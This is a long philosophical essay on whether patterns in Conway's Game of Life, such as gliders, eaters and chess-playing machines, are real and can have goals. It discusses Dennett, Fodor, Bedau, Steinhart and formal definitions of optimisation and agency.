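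That last requirement is meant to limit the number of real patterns, but it may exclude too many. McAllister says that it leaves at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one. If he has read them correctly, Jones and Brown can't both be right about the dots, and the grid can't contain both a Turing machine and a chess player. Dennett's looser test allows both descriptions in each case, which seems better, since each supports predictions that would otherwise take far more work.

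### Five views about beliefs

Dennett arranges five philosophers by how real they think beliefs are. All five agree that we predict each other very successfully by talking about beliefs and desires, but disagree about why this works.

Jerry Fodor, at one end, thinks beliefs are sentences in the brain, written in a "language of thought", a view Dennett nicknames "industrial-strength Realism". Donald Davidson thinks beliefs are real but can be correctly reported in more than one way, much as a thermometer can be marked in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Dennett calls his own position "mild realism". Richard Rorty thinks the pattern is only in the eyes of those who see it. Paul Churchland, at the other end, thinks there are no beliefs and that neuroscience will eventually replace all talk of them.

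Dennett argues against Rorty by comparing astrology with folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want. Astrologers also see an elaborate system of patterns in events, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns to others, never by betting on them. People who bet on the patterns of folk psychology win. This seems to me the strongest argument in the paper, because it answers the charge that a pattern is a shared illusion with a test that an illusion would fail.

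Dennett accepts, in reply to Churchland, that a description of neurons would predict some of what folk psychology misses, just as the rule predicts what the chess stance misses. But a description that is hardly shorter than the bit map takes too much work to use, so it can't replace one that a person can keep in their head. Churchland is betting that neuroscience will find a description that is both more accurate and easy to use, and Dennett offers to discuss the odds.

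Dennett disagrees with Davidson about cases where two good interpretations make different predictions. Readings on two thermometer scales never conflict in this way. But two people who know Ella well might each predict her behavior successfully for years, attributing occasional failures to noise, and still disagree about what she will do when facing a momentous decision. Dennett thinks there may then be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

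Dennett's footnote about machines is easier to check against Life. It describes two observers who agree on everything an artefact will do but take it for different Turing machines, each of which makes occasional errors, and who disagree about which events are the errors. Dennett says the question of which machine it really is has no answer. Rendell could tell us which machine he meant to build, but a pattern that formed by chance in an infinite random field has no designer to ask, so Dennett's conclusion is hard to avoid there.

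### What Fodor can fairly demand

Fodor's position is more reasonable than its nickname suggests. The squares in Dennett's frames are there because a program printed them and then added noise. Likewise, if talk of beliefs predicts behaviour despite the noise of ordinary life, the obvious explanation is that something in the head has the structure that such talk describes. Fodor and Ernest Lepore also argued from evolution that if creatures don't really have beliefs, their beliefs can't have helped them to survive.

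Life's infinite grid also has room for a second chess machine that makes the same moves as the first but looks each one up in an enormous table with a reply to every possible position. We can predict both machines equally well by taking the intentional stance, but only the first works out its moves. Someone who thinks that wanting to win involves weighing up moves will say that Dennett's test fails to distinguish the two machines.

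In his reply about explanation, Dennett uses another set of black dots, densest around five evenly spaced columns and thinning out gradually between them, with no edges. He then ran a process that repeatedly picked a random vertical strip three dots high and gave the whole strip its majority colour. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although no step contained instructions for drawing bars. He thinks our belief reports might become sharp in a similar way, when a person has to squeeze something complicated into separate words.

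Dennett replies that the argument from evolution would also show that a low centre of gravity can't help a sailboat stay upright. He also doubts that anyone could find beliefs in a head without interpreting the whole person. If some people tick "p" and "if p then q" on a questionnaire but deny q, the best explanation may be that they misunderstood the sentences. Finding the sentences written in their brains would not settle it, because an investigator would still have to show that the sentences were stored as beliefs and not just memorised. She would also have to assume that the person mostly makes sense in order to translate them.

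A chess program partly supports both Dennett and Fodor. If the program scores positions partly by how many squares its pieces can reach, it will tend to bring its queen out early, and an opponent would do well to assume that it "thinks" it should. No line of the program mentions this, so Fodor's search of the tape would not find it. The same search would find the board position, the candidate moves and their scores, all stored as separate symbols that the program uses to choose a move. Only some of what we attribute to the machine, then, has the inner structure that Fodor requires. The machine with the table lacks the scores as well, though we can find that out only by examining it from the design stance.

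John Haugeland raised another worry, which Dennett reports in the same reply and takes more seriously than the bare feeling that machines don't really believe things. People are social in ways that chess computers are not, and this may matter to what kind of states they have. A human player can be ashamed of cheating, and other players will object if she moves a rook diagonally. Dennett's usual answer is that the machine's states let us predict and explain it, whatever we call them. That defends the reality of the pattern, but it leaves open whether "wants to win" means the same thing for a machine as for a person.

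### Whether the pattern depends on the observer

Dennett admits that patterns have a "loose but unbreakable link" to observers. Rewriting frame B as hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, hides the squares because groups of four don't line up with blocks of ten. Expert chess players can accurately recall a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse with randomly placed pieces. A sceptic might conclude that the patterns exist only for people with the right eyes or training.

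The examples show that noticing a pattern depends on the observer, but the frame has a short description whether or not anyone reads it in a helpful format. The length of that description does depend on the language it is written in. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another can change the shortest length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. With 900 dots, that change could easily outweigh the 175 bits that frame A saves, so whether a single frame counts as having a real pattern depends partly on the language. With $10^{13}$ cells, the choice of language hardly matters.

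McAllister presses a more radical objection, in a 2026 collection on Dennett's paper. Dennett had planned to answer each chapter but died before he could, as co-editor Tyler Millhouse explains in the University of Arizona College of Information Science's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026). McAllister's starting point is that one can write any data $E$ as any pattern $A$ of the same length plus a remainder:

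$$E = A + R_A.$$

Data that one scientist discards are often evidence for another. Astronomers who studied the spectra of stars discarded the lines caused by ozone in the Earth's atmosphere, and in 2005 Elizabeth Griffin used those lines to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. McAllister concludes that no criterion separates real patterns from unreal ones, and that if any pattern is real, all are.

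McAllister objects to the compression test because the same pattern can give the shortest description of one set of data but not of another, merely because the noise differs. That is a problem for someone who wants to infer which causes exist, but less of one for Dennett, who defined what it is for a pattern to be real *in some data*. McAllister objects to the prediction test because a pattern that fits new data badly is still present, only with more noise, and he argues that any limit on the noise is arbitrary. But Jones's limit isn't arbitrary, because he stops winning money if his pattern predicts no better than chance.

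McAllister also argues that since the world causes all the data, something in the world must cause every component of it. This doesn't follow. A farmer with five sheep can write five as a hundred minus ninety-five, and nothing in the field has to explain the hundred. On the Life grid, one can describe a lone glider as Gosper's gun plus a remainder that cancels most of the gun's cells, but anyone who uses that description to predict a new glider every 30 steps will be wrong. The ozone lines show that data can contain many more real patterns than one person has a use for, but not that every component is a real pattern.

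Physicists also describe one thing in two ways, as particles at a small scale and as a continuous fluid at a larger one, but they don't treat the descriptions as rivals. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, thinks Dennett's idea partly explains how both can be right. For the rest of the explanation, he relies on the view that mathematical structure is more basic than objects.

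### Can a glider play chess?

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam claimed that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*). An abstract finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If Putnam is right, a rock implements every such machine, and we learn nothing about a pattern in Life by saying that it plays chess.

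The trick is easy to perform on the grid because a glider in empty space is never in the same place twice. If we let its first position mean the first move in the record of an 80-move chess game, its second position the second move, and so on to the end, then under this mapping the glider has played the game.

The mapping contains all the chess, and the glider serves only as a counter. With about thirty legal moves to choose from each time, a record of 80 moves takes roughly 400 bits, and the mapping has to include that record. This is the trick of naming the frames again, with the information moved into a codebook whose length nobody has counted. The mapping also covers only one game. If the opponent had played something else on the second move, the glider would have carried on unchanged, and someone would have had to write a new mapping.

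Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, turns this reply into a formal test. He treats an interpretation as a pair of functions, one from states of the physical system to states of the abstract machine, and the other from inputs to the machine to things one could do to the physical system. Whatever the machine would have done with a different input must also have a counterpart in the physical system. Among interpretations that meet this condition, he prefers the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

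A more cunning opponent can get round the codebook problem by putting a chess program into the mapping. Whatever the other player does, the mapping calculates a good reply and assigns that move to the glider's present position. Such a mapping can be fairly short, since programmers have written simple chess programs in less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. The mapping for the real machine should still be shorter, because the machine has already calculated the move and the interpreter doesn't need a chess program to read it. She needs only about 44 bits to specify one place on a grid three million cells across, plus the code that turns groups of gliders into symbols.

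Betting separates the two cases more clearly than length does. A spectator who predicts the real machine's next move can be wrong, because the gliders may encode a different one. A bet on the glider can't lose, because the mapping counts whatever it does as the right move, so the spectator learns nothing by winning.

Millhouse later applied the idea to patterns in general in *Really Real Patterns* (2022). In that paper, a system exhibits a pattern well if a short program can interpret it that way. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where he then worked, he thought Dennett had left out the interpretation that data often need before anyone can compress them. As an example of what can go wrong, he cites a brain scan of a dead salmon that showed a signal correlated with taking another's point of view.

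The criterion has trouble with computers that run on other computers. A chess program on Rendell's universal machine would be built from symbols, which are built from gliders, which are built from cells, and each layer adds to the interpretation. The computer scientist David Joslin argued that ordinary software already involves mappings so complicated that they are a problem for accounts based on mapping. Millhouse replies in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* that Joslin overstates the complexity, but also raises a new problem for simplicity criteria and offers only a tentative solution.

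Others have answered Putnam's claim without ranking mappings by length. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, David Chalmers argues that the claim shows the need for a better account of what it means for a physical system to implement a computation, but does not undermine the foundations of artificial intelligence. *Computation in Context* (2024) accepts that a system computes only relative to some scheme for labelling its states, but argues that there can be good reasons to choose one scheme over another. For the Life machine, the reason would be that the same few groups of gliders keep the same meaning at every move of every game, whoever is watching.

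## The argument that a pattern is nothing but the rule at work

A sceptic can accept that groups of gliders in a chess machine keep the same meaning from game to game and still deny that the machine wants to win. Each glider goes where it goes because cells follow the rule, and the rule has nothing to do with chess. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. The rule fixes every change in every cell.
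2. The rule has no aims.
3. A pattern is nothing but cells changing.
4. Therefore, no pattern has aims.

The premises are all true, or nearly so, but the same reasoning leads to false conclusions when we replace "having aims" with another property.

### Properties that no cell has

A glider moves, although neither the rule nor any cell does. In *The Existence of Software*, Steinhart compares it to a pattern of light crossing a scoreboard while the bulbs stay put. If a pattern were nothing but cells changing, then by the same reasoning no pattern would move.

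Addition is harder to dismiss as an illusion than the glider's motion. Buckingham and Niemiec's glider adder adds 14 and 3, even though each cell holds only one bit, too little to store the number 14, and the only arithmetic in the rule is counting up to eight neighbours.

Some properties do carry over from the rule to patterns. For example, no pattern can travel faster than one cell per step, because no cell can influence another faster than that. The sceptic therefore has to show that having aims is more like obeying this speed limit than like moving or adding. The premises can't show this because they include no account of what it is to have an aim. The argument's failure is not evidence that any pattern has aims.

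### Gliders as objects

The phrase "nothing but cells" in premise 3 can mean either that a glider consists of cells or that gliders don't really exist. In the formal definition described earlier, Steinhart took no side on whether gliders exist. In *The Existence of Software* he argues that they do exist, as physical objects with locations and causal powers.

Steinhart's test is whether a program can generate a pattern's later states from its starting state without using the Life rule. The glider's program has four entries, each giving the next shape and any shift of the centre. The eater's program also takes an input, because what an eater does next depends on whether a glider is arriving. He thinks the R pentomino's explosion fails the test because it can only be generated by running the rule.

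In one of Steinhart's examples, a glider crashes into a blinker and both disappear, an outcome that does not follow from either pattern's program. He worries that if patterns depend on cells in this way, they are epiphenomena, by-products with no independent existence. To avoid that conclusion, he argues that cells and gliders both follow if-then rules and so have an equal right to complete their programs. On this view, the glider must complete its program on some other Life grid, where no blinker is in its path.

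This is a strange consequence to accept, and the two kinds of rule don't have the same standing anyway, because the Life rule never fails on any Life grid, while the glider's program fails whenever there is a collision. Steinhart would do better to reject the step from "depends on cells" to "has no effects", since a wave depends on water and can still knock down a sandcastle.

### Whether the cells leave anything for a goal to do

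The sceptic has a better argument, the exclusion argument, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim pressed in debates about whether minds can affect bodies. It doesn't rely on an inference from parts to wholes.

Suppose the chess machine sends out the gliders that stand for a knight move. The rule and the cells at the previous step are enough to produce those gliders. If the machine's desire to win also helped produce them, then either the cells would have produced the same gliders without it, and the desire added nothing, or the desire made some cell depart from the rule, which never happens. So even if the machine has a goal, the goal has no effect on what the machine does.

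The philosopher Mark Bedau answers with a simpler case in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. A gun fires a glider every 46 steps, and one cell in the stream's path, cell 17, flashes on and off as each glider passes. Bedau says the cell is live for four steps and then dead for 42, but tracing the glider's shapes shows that it also comes back to life for one step as the tail passes. Either way, the gun causes the flashing, and no cell breaks the rule.

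Bedau thinks the gun and its cells aren't rival causes, because when the gun causes something, that is just its cells causing it, added up over the grid and over many steps. Kim also found it puzzling that a higher-level thing could act on the conditions it arises from. Bedau replies that the gun affects later states of cells, including its own cells, but never the state that makes it a gun at that moment.

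This protects the gun's effects, but a sceptic can ask why anyone should still mention the gun. If cells do everything the gun does, an account of the cells seems to leave nothing out. Bedau imagines debris that happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders along the same line. The only explanation of that stream is the history of each cell involved. When a real gun emits an identical stream, the cell histories leave out two facts. The gun would have sent more gliders if something had destroyed the first six, and a different gun firing the same gliders from the same place would have produced the same stream through different cell histories.

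Interventionist accounts of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward did much to develop, turn this into a general test. Roughly, X causes Y if an outside change to X would change Y, provided the change doesn't reach Y by some other route. Removing the gun leaves cell 17 dead, but replacing it with another gun that fires the same stream doesn't change the flashing. So cell 17's behaviour depends on whether there is a suitable gun there, and much less on which cells make up the gun.

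Nobody can remove the gun while holding its cells fixed, because a gun consists of its cells. A defender of Kim will object that the test therefore never separates the gun's contribution from theirs. That is true, but it is strange to ask for that separation here. It makes sense for two distinct causes, such as a switch and a fuse, where one can change while the other stays the same.

The test also works on the chess machine. Reversing the score in its program changes what it plays, but rebuilding it from different guns and reflectors with the same program does not. The machine's ranking of positions therefore makes a difference to what it plays, in the same sense as the gun makes a difference to cell 17. The rival machine that looks up every move in an enormous table has no such score to reverse. The sceptic's complaint has some force there, because "it wants to win" predicts the moves but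 does not refer to anything inside the machine that an engineer could change to alter them.

### What follows only by simulation

Bedau's wider aim is to show that emergence is a respectable scientific idea. The term usually refers to wholes that depend on their parts and yet are somehow independent of them, which sounds contradictory. In its strongest form, emergence involves new causal powers that the parts can't explain. Bedau finds no evidence that such powers play any role in science, and they can't exist on the Life grid, where the rule determines every change. The weakest form requires only that a whole have a property its parts can't have. This is too easy to satisfy, since even a circle has a shape and its points don't.

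In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) proposed an intermediate form of emergence, which he called "innocent". A property of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the complete facts about the system's parts, but only by simulating their local interactions step by step.

Bedau compares Life with two more predictable rules. Under All Life, every cell is live at the next step, whatever its previous state. Under Spreading Life, a dead cell with a live neighbour comes to life and live cells never die, so one live cell becomes a growing square. We can tell whether the R pentomino would grow for ever under either of these rules without running them. In Life, according to Bedau, the only way to find out that it stops growing is to run the rule. A calculator of unlimited speed would get the answer sooner, but it would still have to go through the steps.

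I think weak emergence picks out the wrong patterns to account for goals. A weakly emergent pattern is nothing over and above its cells, yet nobody can simply read it off the rule. The exact debris that a random field leaves behind is weakly emergent. So is the exact result under a variant that Bedau calls 2-2 Life, in which a cell is live next if it has exactly two live neighbours, and nearly every start grows into what he calls "slime". Gliders and guns are much more predictable. Anyone who works through one cycle of a gun in empty space can predict the rest, because the cycle repeats. The chess machine's aim is useful to a predictor for a similar reason, since it lets her predict what the machine will do without working through every cell.

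Bedau does call being a glider gun a weakly emergent property, which is hard to reconcile with the short cut. He says that weak emergence comes in degrees and that only some of it matters. He thinks the need to simulate the debris that emitted six gliders by accident is just an obstacle to our understanding. He takes the gun more seriously because an unlimited variety of cell arrangements are guns and all of them fire regular streams, a fact about the grid that a list of one gun's cells omits. This regularity across many arrangements is a stronger reason to think patterns are real than the difficulty of deriving them.

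Others doubt that difficulty of derivation can tell us what exists. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Jessica Wilson objected in 2013 that Bedau's notion of weak emergence concerns only what can be known, and Joshua Epstein accused him of trying to preserve a "mystery gap" between large-scale and small-scale facts. Bedau replies that his notion depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Finding a new short cut would therefore change which properties people think are weakly emergent, but not which ones are.

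### The argument that computers cannot think

The sceptic can also use Life to argue that computers could never have cognitive states. Robert Verrill, a Dominican friar with a doctorate in mathematics, does this in Mind Matters' *Can a Game Prove That Computers Could Really Think?* (2018). He accepts that a universal Turing machine can do anything an ordinary computer can, and that Life can do anything a universal Turing machine can. Defenders of artificial intelligence, who believe that computers will one day have cognitive states, conclude from this that Life could have them too. Verrill holds that Life never could, and so concludes that computers never could either.

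Both arguments are valid if "do anything" covers whatever thinking requires. Both require the same verdict on computers and Life, as the last sections did for the laptop and the grid. So Verrill needs a reason to be confident about Life.

He grants Dennett, for the sake of argument, that a thing with cognitive states must be able to change its internal state in response to its surroundings, then looks for something on the grid that could qualify, beginning with single cells. A cell's neighbours can be arranged in 256 ways, but the cell distinguishes only three kinds of arrangement, those with two live neighbours, those with three and all the others. Nobody had claimed that this is thinking, and it clearly isn't. Rendell's universal machine has 13 states and 8 symbols, so it can respond differently to up to 104 combinations of state and symbol, and its behaviour over a longer period depends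 on its whole tape.

Verrill's more interesting objection is to larger systems. He says Dennett is vague about what makes a group of cells a system, and if any group counts, the boundaries may only reflect how we think about the grid. He argues that the states of the cells account for everything that happens, so by Occam's razor we should not add further entities. He suspects that Dennett resists this only because nothing in Life could have cognitive states without them, which would be reasoning backwards from the desired conclusion.

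The objection would hold if Dennett had no other reason to believe in patterns, but he also defends them with frames of dots that have nothing to do with minds. The test of replacing one gun with another gives a further reason to pick out some groups of cells over others. A random scatter of cells has no program like the eater's, and we learn nothing by replacing it with a similar scatter. Occam's razor does not rule out gliders either, because a glider is not something added to the cells, just as a brick wall is not something added to its bricks.

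The razor would also eliminate too much, because if the particles in a brain account for everything it does, the same reasoning removes neurons and thoughts along with gliders. Verrill could reply that particles don't account for everything a human being does, but then his argument would depend on his view of human beings, and Life would add little to it. His last step is also too quick, since the lack of an obvious way for Life to have cognitive states doesn't show that there is no way. He does show that anyone who expects a conventional computer to think has to accept that a large enough arrangement of live and dead squares could think too. People who find that absurd are entitled to count it against the idea that a conventional computer could think.

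### Avoiding harm with only one possible future

In the second chapter of *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett goes further than in his earlier paper, using Life to argue that determinism, the thesis that only one future is physically possible at any instant, doesn't make everything inevitable. Life hobbyists want their creations to survive, so they prefer parts that can eat an approaching pattern, get out of its way, deflect it or repair themselves afterwards. Dennett treats these parts as avoiders.

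The philosopher Helen Steward sets out Daniel Dennett's reasoning in *Determinism and Inevitability* (2006). In some deterministic worlds, avoiders avoid harms. Whatever they avoid is avoidable, and "inevitable" means "unavoidable", so in some deterministic worlds not everything is inevitable.

Dennett invents an opponent, Conrad, who protests that real avoidance changes something that was going to happen. On a Life grid, everything that the rule was going to bring about happens. Dennett answers with a baseball player who ducks. Light from the ball set off the player's reflexes, so the ball was never going to hit him, but he still avoided it. According to Gonzaga University's *MAR 10*, a page of course notes on the chapter, Dennett adds that a batter can also let the ball hit him on purpose, to get on base. The notes also report his answer to the objection that Life's designers do the avoiding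 for their patterns, which is that a process without foresight, such as evolution, can produce things that have foresight.

Steward isn't persuaded, because people who think determinism makes everything inevitable mean everything that happens, so a collision that didn't happen is not a counterexample. Dennett would have to show that the collision could have happened. He can say so if "could" allows for small differences in the starting conditions, since a slightly different grid might have contained the collision. But "inevitable" also has a strict sense, in which the starting conditions stay exactly as they were, and in that sense whatever happens on a Life grid is inevitable. She thinks it is largely a matter of terminology whether we say that Life patterns avoid things, as long as we don't imply that those things could have happened.

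That is a real problem for Dennett's account of free will, but less of one for the question of goals. A chess program on a laptop is also deterministic, and people don't conclude from this that it isn't trying to win. To find out whether a pattern dodges gliders, an engineer would vary the starting conditions slightly, sending gliders along different paths to see whether it dodges those too. Dennett told the magazine Reason that "Fatalism is determinism with you left out", and a pattern whose response depends on the glider's path is not left out in that way.

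### Existence, effects and goals

Words like "eater" and "avoider" make it easy to confuse three claims about a pattern: that it exists, that it has effects of its own, and that it has goals. Each needs its own evidence. A short description, or a program like Steinhart's, supports the claim that a glider exists. We can test whether it has effects of its own by adding or removing it and seeing what changes. The glider passes this test because its arrival can destroy a blinker, but neither this nor the evidence that it exists shows that it has a goal.

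Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, distinguishes causation from control by comparing remote control with a ballistic trajectory. Someone who throws a stone causes its flight but can't steer it after letting go. Gliders are ballistic in this sense. A gun sends a glider toward an eater, but if someone moves the eater out of the way, the glider flies past where the eater was.

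The eater is a harder case because it survives the collision by returning to its own shape. But it doesn't respond to the glider until their cells are close enough to interact, and it can't adjust to a glider that arrives slightly off line. The ducking batter has earlier warning, because light reaches him before the ball does. A Life engineer could try to give a machine similar warning with a distant detector that reacts to the first glider of a stream by sending a lightweight spaceship back to the machine. The spaceship moves one cell every two steps along a row or column, while a glider takes four, so it could arrive before the remaining gliders, and the machine could put an eater in their path.

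## Testing definitions of goal-directedness on Life patterns

An eater that recovers from a collision looks slightly goal-directed, and so would a machine that puts an eater in a glider's path. Whether either has a goal depends on the definition of a goal, and researchers have proposed definitions precise enough to test on Life patterns. Some are based on where a system ends up when its surroundings vary. Others are based on whether we predict the system better by assigning it a goal or by describing its mechanism.

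### Small targets and broad basins

Alex Flint defined an *optimising system* as one that moves towards a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. For example, a program can find the square root of 2 by repeatedly replacing its guess $x$ with the average of $x$ and $2/x$. Starting from 1, it gets 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422. If someone changes the guess to 10 while the program is running, the program reaches 1.41421 six steps later. A satellite is not an optimising system, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it doesn't return.

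A system is more *robust* if it can absorb more kinds of disturbance, and larger ones. It is *retargetable* if a small change would make it head for a different target. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes, but a fence would stop it. A robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the fence, and changing a few bits of the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top instead.

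Krakovna and Kumar, in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, turned these two measures into definitions for Life. They work on AI safety and want to understand agents that are part of the world they act on. Most practical AI research avoids the difficulty of studying such agents by fixing a boundary between agent and environment in advance. Life has no such boundary, since a pattern and its surroundings are all cells.

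They begin with an operation that puts a pattern $p$ into a context $c$, which is simply another grid. A mask $m$ marks the part of the context that the pattern replaces, normally the pattern's live cells and every cell touching them:

$$c(p)(i,j) = \begin{cases} p(i,j) & \text{if } m(i,j) \text{ is true} \\ c(i,j) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

It makes little sense to ask what an eater would do in other surroundings without an operation that places the same pattern in different grids, because a given grid has only one history. Each context $c$ places a pattern $p$ in a grid $c(p)$. The target $P$ is a set of grids. A pattern $p$ is robust for $P$ within a set of contexts $C$ if, for every $c$ in $C$, the history that starts from $c(p)$ reaches a grid in $P$. The larger $C$ is and the smaller $P$ is, the more the pattern resembles an optimising system.

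Reaching a target doesn't require staying there. For example, a passing glider makes a distant cell live only for a moment. Krakovna and Kumar mention a stricter version, in which the grid must stay in $P$ from some step onwards. The two versions agree if $P$ contains the successor of every grid in it.

### Block, glider and eater

Krakovna and Kumar say that a block is not an optimising system. They compare it to a bottle cap, which stays in place but brings about nothing more specific than its own existence. A block can regrow any one of its four cells, because the gap has exactly three live neighbours. But an extra cell beside it destroys it, as when the stray cell turned a block into a boat.

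They also say the glider isn't goal-directed, and compare it to the satellite. Other patterns can redirect a glider, and it doesn't return to its old path.

The eater passes when the contexts contain only gliders travelling towards it and the target is a single grid with only the eater on it. The grid ends up the same whether a glider starts ten cells away or ten million. A reader pointed out that this holds only for gliders on one particular diagonal. A lone glider's timing doesn't matter because the eater looks the same at every step, but a glider on the wrong diagonal may miss the eater or wreck it.

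Krakovna and Kumar also imagine an eater that moves around looking for patterns to consume. It would be more robust than an ordinary eater, just as the ball is more robust when a robot helps it.

Life engineers have parts that fall between the two. According to a commenter on the post, a still life called Eater 2 can absorb gliders on four adjacent diagonals. The Highway Robber absorbs gliders that pass along its edge but does not affect those on the next diagonal, so a staggered row of Highway Robbers makes a wall. The wall fails if two gliders arrive too close together on the same diagonal.

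Engineers have long suspected that some pattern could absorb a single glider on any path. The commenter proposed surrounding the pattern with a wall that collapses into the same debris wherever a glider hits it, with machinery inside to rebuild the wall. Repairs would be so slow that a second glider arriving a million steps later could still destroy everything. The commenter also called it an open problem whether any pattern can recover from a change to any single cell. By Flint's standard, the best parts in Life are optimising systems only within narrow limits.

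### Turning a gun and changing a tape

Krakovna and Kumar call a pattern retargetable for a set of targets if, for each target, a small change to the pattern makes it robust for that target in the same set of contexts. Their first example is a glider gun at the centre of the grid. Each of the four targets is a glider in a different quadrant, and turning the gun switches between them. The contexts are still lifes that don't touch the gun or its possible lines of fire.

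The second example is a Turing machine that computes some function $f$. For each input $x$, the target is an output tape containing $f(x)$, and writing a different $x$ on the input tape changes the target.

These examples set a low bar for goal-directedness. A lone glider passes the same test as the gun, because changing two squares turns it into its mirror image, which flies into a neighbouring quadrant. Changing at most six squares can send it into any quadrant. The Turing machine example has a similar problem. If a machine doubles the number of 1s on its tape, writing three 1s instead of two produces six instead of four, but it would be odd to say that this gives the machine a new goal, since it still doubles its input.

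Reversing a chess program's score is a better example of retargeting, because the program responds to whatever its opponent does both before and after the change. Krakovna and Kumar account for this by calling a pattern more retargetable if its set of contexts is larger, but the contexts for the gun and the Turing machine add only still lifes that never touch them.

### Stray cells, ash and the size of a target

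Krakovna and Kumar first listed the empty grid as an optimising system because it becomes empty again after someone adds a few isolated cells. They then realised that any finite pattern would qualify for the same reason. For example, a lone live cell added far from a block dies at the next step, leaving only the block. The cell can go in infinitely many places, so the block has an enormous basin of attraction and a single target, even though it does nothing.

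Ash is a worse problem for Flint's definition. A board whose edges wrap round has finitely many possible grids, so every start eventually leads to a repeating cycle. A repeating grid always has a predecessor, so it can't contain any pattern that no earlier grid can produce. On a large enough board, nearly every random grid contains such a pattern, so the repeating grids are a tiny share of the total. The board still ends in one of them if any cells are changed along the way, so the whole board moves from the broadest possible basin to a relatively tiny target.

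Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which counts a decision-maker as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its choices well by supposing that it is maximising some quantity. By this definition, a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't influence. A stray cell dies with or without a block elsewhere on the grid, so the block can't be goal-directed towards its death. A wrapped board ends in a cycle whatever pattern we put on it, so no pattern can be goal-directed towards that either. But an eater does influence what happens to a glider, which would fly on if the eater weren't in its path.

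The same rule makes it less clear whether a block is an optimising system. If we judge a block by its role in Gosper's gun, where it clears away beehives, it qualifies about as well as an eater does.

It is also unclear how to measure whether a target is small. Krakovna and Kumar consider several measures and don't settle on one. Counting the grids in a target can't separate most of the interesting cases, because "a glider somewhere on an otherwise empty grid" and "a block somewhere on an otherwise empty grid" both contain infinitely many. They also suggest using the length of the shortest program that describes the target. By that measure, "any grid at all" would be one of the smallest targets because its description is very short, even though it is the easiest target to reach.

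Robustness and retargetability may also conflict. If a small change can give a pattern a new target, something in its surroundings may make that change by accident. For example, the Turing machine can't be robust in contexts that alter its input. But a retargetable pattern may still be robust to other disturbances. Anyone can retarget a thermostat by turning its dial, yet it keeps a room at the same temperature through changes in the weather because the weather doesn't turn the dial. A Life engineer would have to protect a pattern's equivalent of the dial from passing gliders, which is hard when no part is known to survive every collision.

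### Agents and devices

Dennett's intentional stance suggests instead that a system has a goal if assigning it one is the best way to predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this criterion into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of description. A *device* description maps what has happened so far directly to probabilities for the next output. An *agent* description specifies a quantity to maximise and assumes that the system usually chooses the best available action.

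Let $M_d$ be the average probability that the device descriptions gave to the system's actual outputs, with greater weight for descriptions that the observer thought likelier at the start, and let $M_g$ be the same for agent descriptions. If the observer begins with no preference between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{history}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

In their informal examples, Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well without searching ahead. Its device description is a huge list of numbers, while its agent description is just that it wants to win.

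Orseau and colleagues tested the calculation on a triangle moving around a small maze, with four coloured balloons as its possible goals. The devices reacted only to the square in front of them and their last move, which gives 24 situations and about $10^{14}$ possible devices. The scores below are minus the natural logarithm of $M_d$ and $M_g$, so the description with the lower score is favoured, and each point of difference multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7.

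| Movement of the triangle | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path gives odds of more than 900 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The test also classifies the triangle on the slow route as an agent, because chance reactions would rarely reach a balloon that is so hard to get to. It classifies a triangle that turns whenever it faces a wall as a device, even though one might say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls". Neither description fits the random path well, but the test has no third option, so it still gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device.

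### Is an eater an agent?

Suppose an engineer fires 200 gliders at an eater, twenty along each of ten neighbouring diagonals, and replaces the eater if it breaks. The eater ends up whole and alone only with gliders on the fourth diagonal, so it succeeds 20 times. An agent that wanted to be alone on the grid, and could bring this about, would have succeeded far more often. Orseau and colleagues' formula for agents with an unknown error rate gives this goal a score of about 68, where a lower score means a better fit. Their formula for devices, with one entry per diagonal, gives about 30. The eater is therefore a device, at odds of roughly $10^{16}$ to 1.

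An opponent could defend the agent description by changing the goal. The eater might want to survive gliders on the fourth diagonal and fail with gliders on the other nine. That goal fits all 200 results and scores about 5 before any penalty for complexity. But it only restates the device's table as a set of wants, so an observer who gives less weight to longer descriptions gains nothing from it. If the engineer fires only along the fourth diagonal, "it eats what arrives" and "it wants to be alone" are about equally good descriptions, and the eater becomes a borderline case like the thermostat.

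The chess machine on the grid would count as an agent under this calculation, for the same reason AlphaGo's network does. Its rival, which looks up every move in an enormous table, would also count as one because the calculation uses only behaviour.

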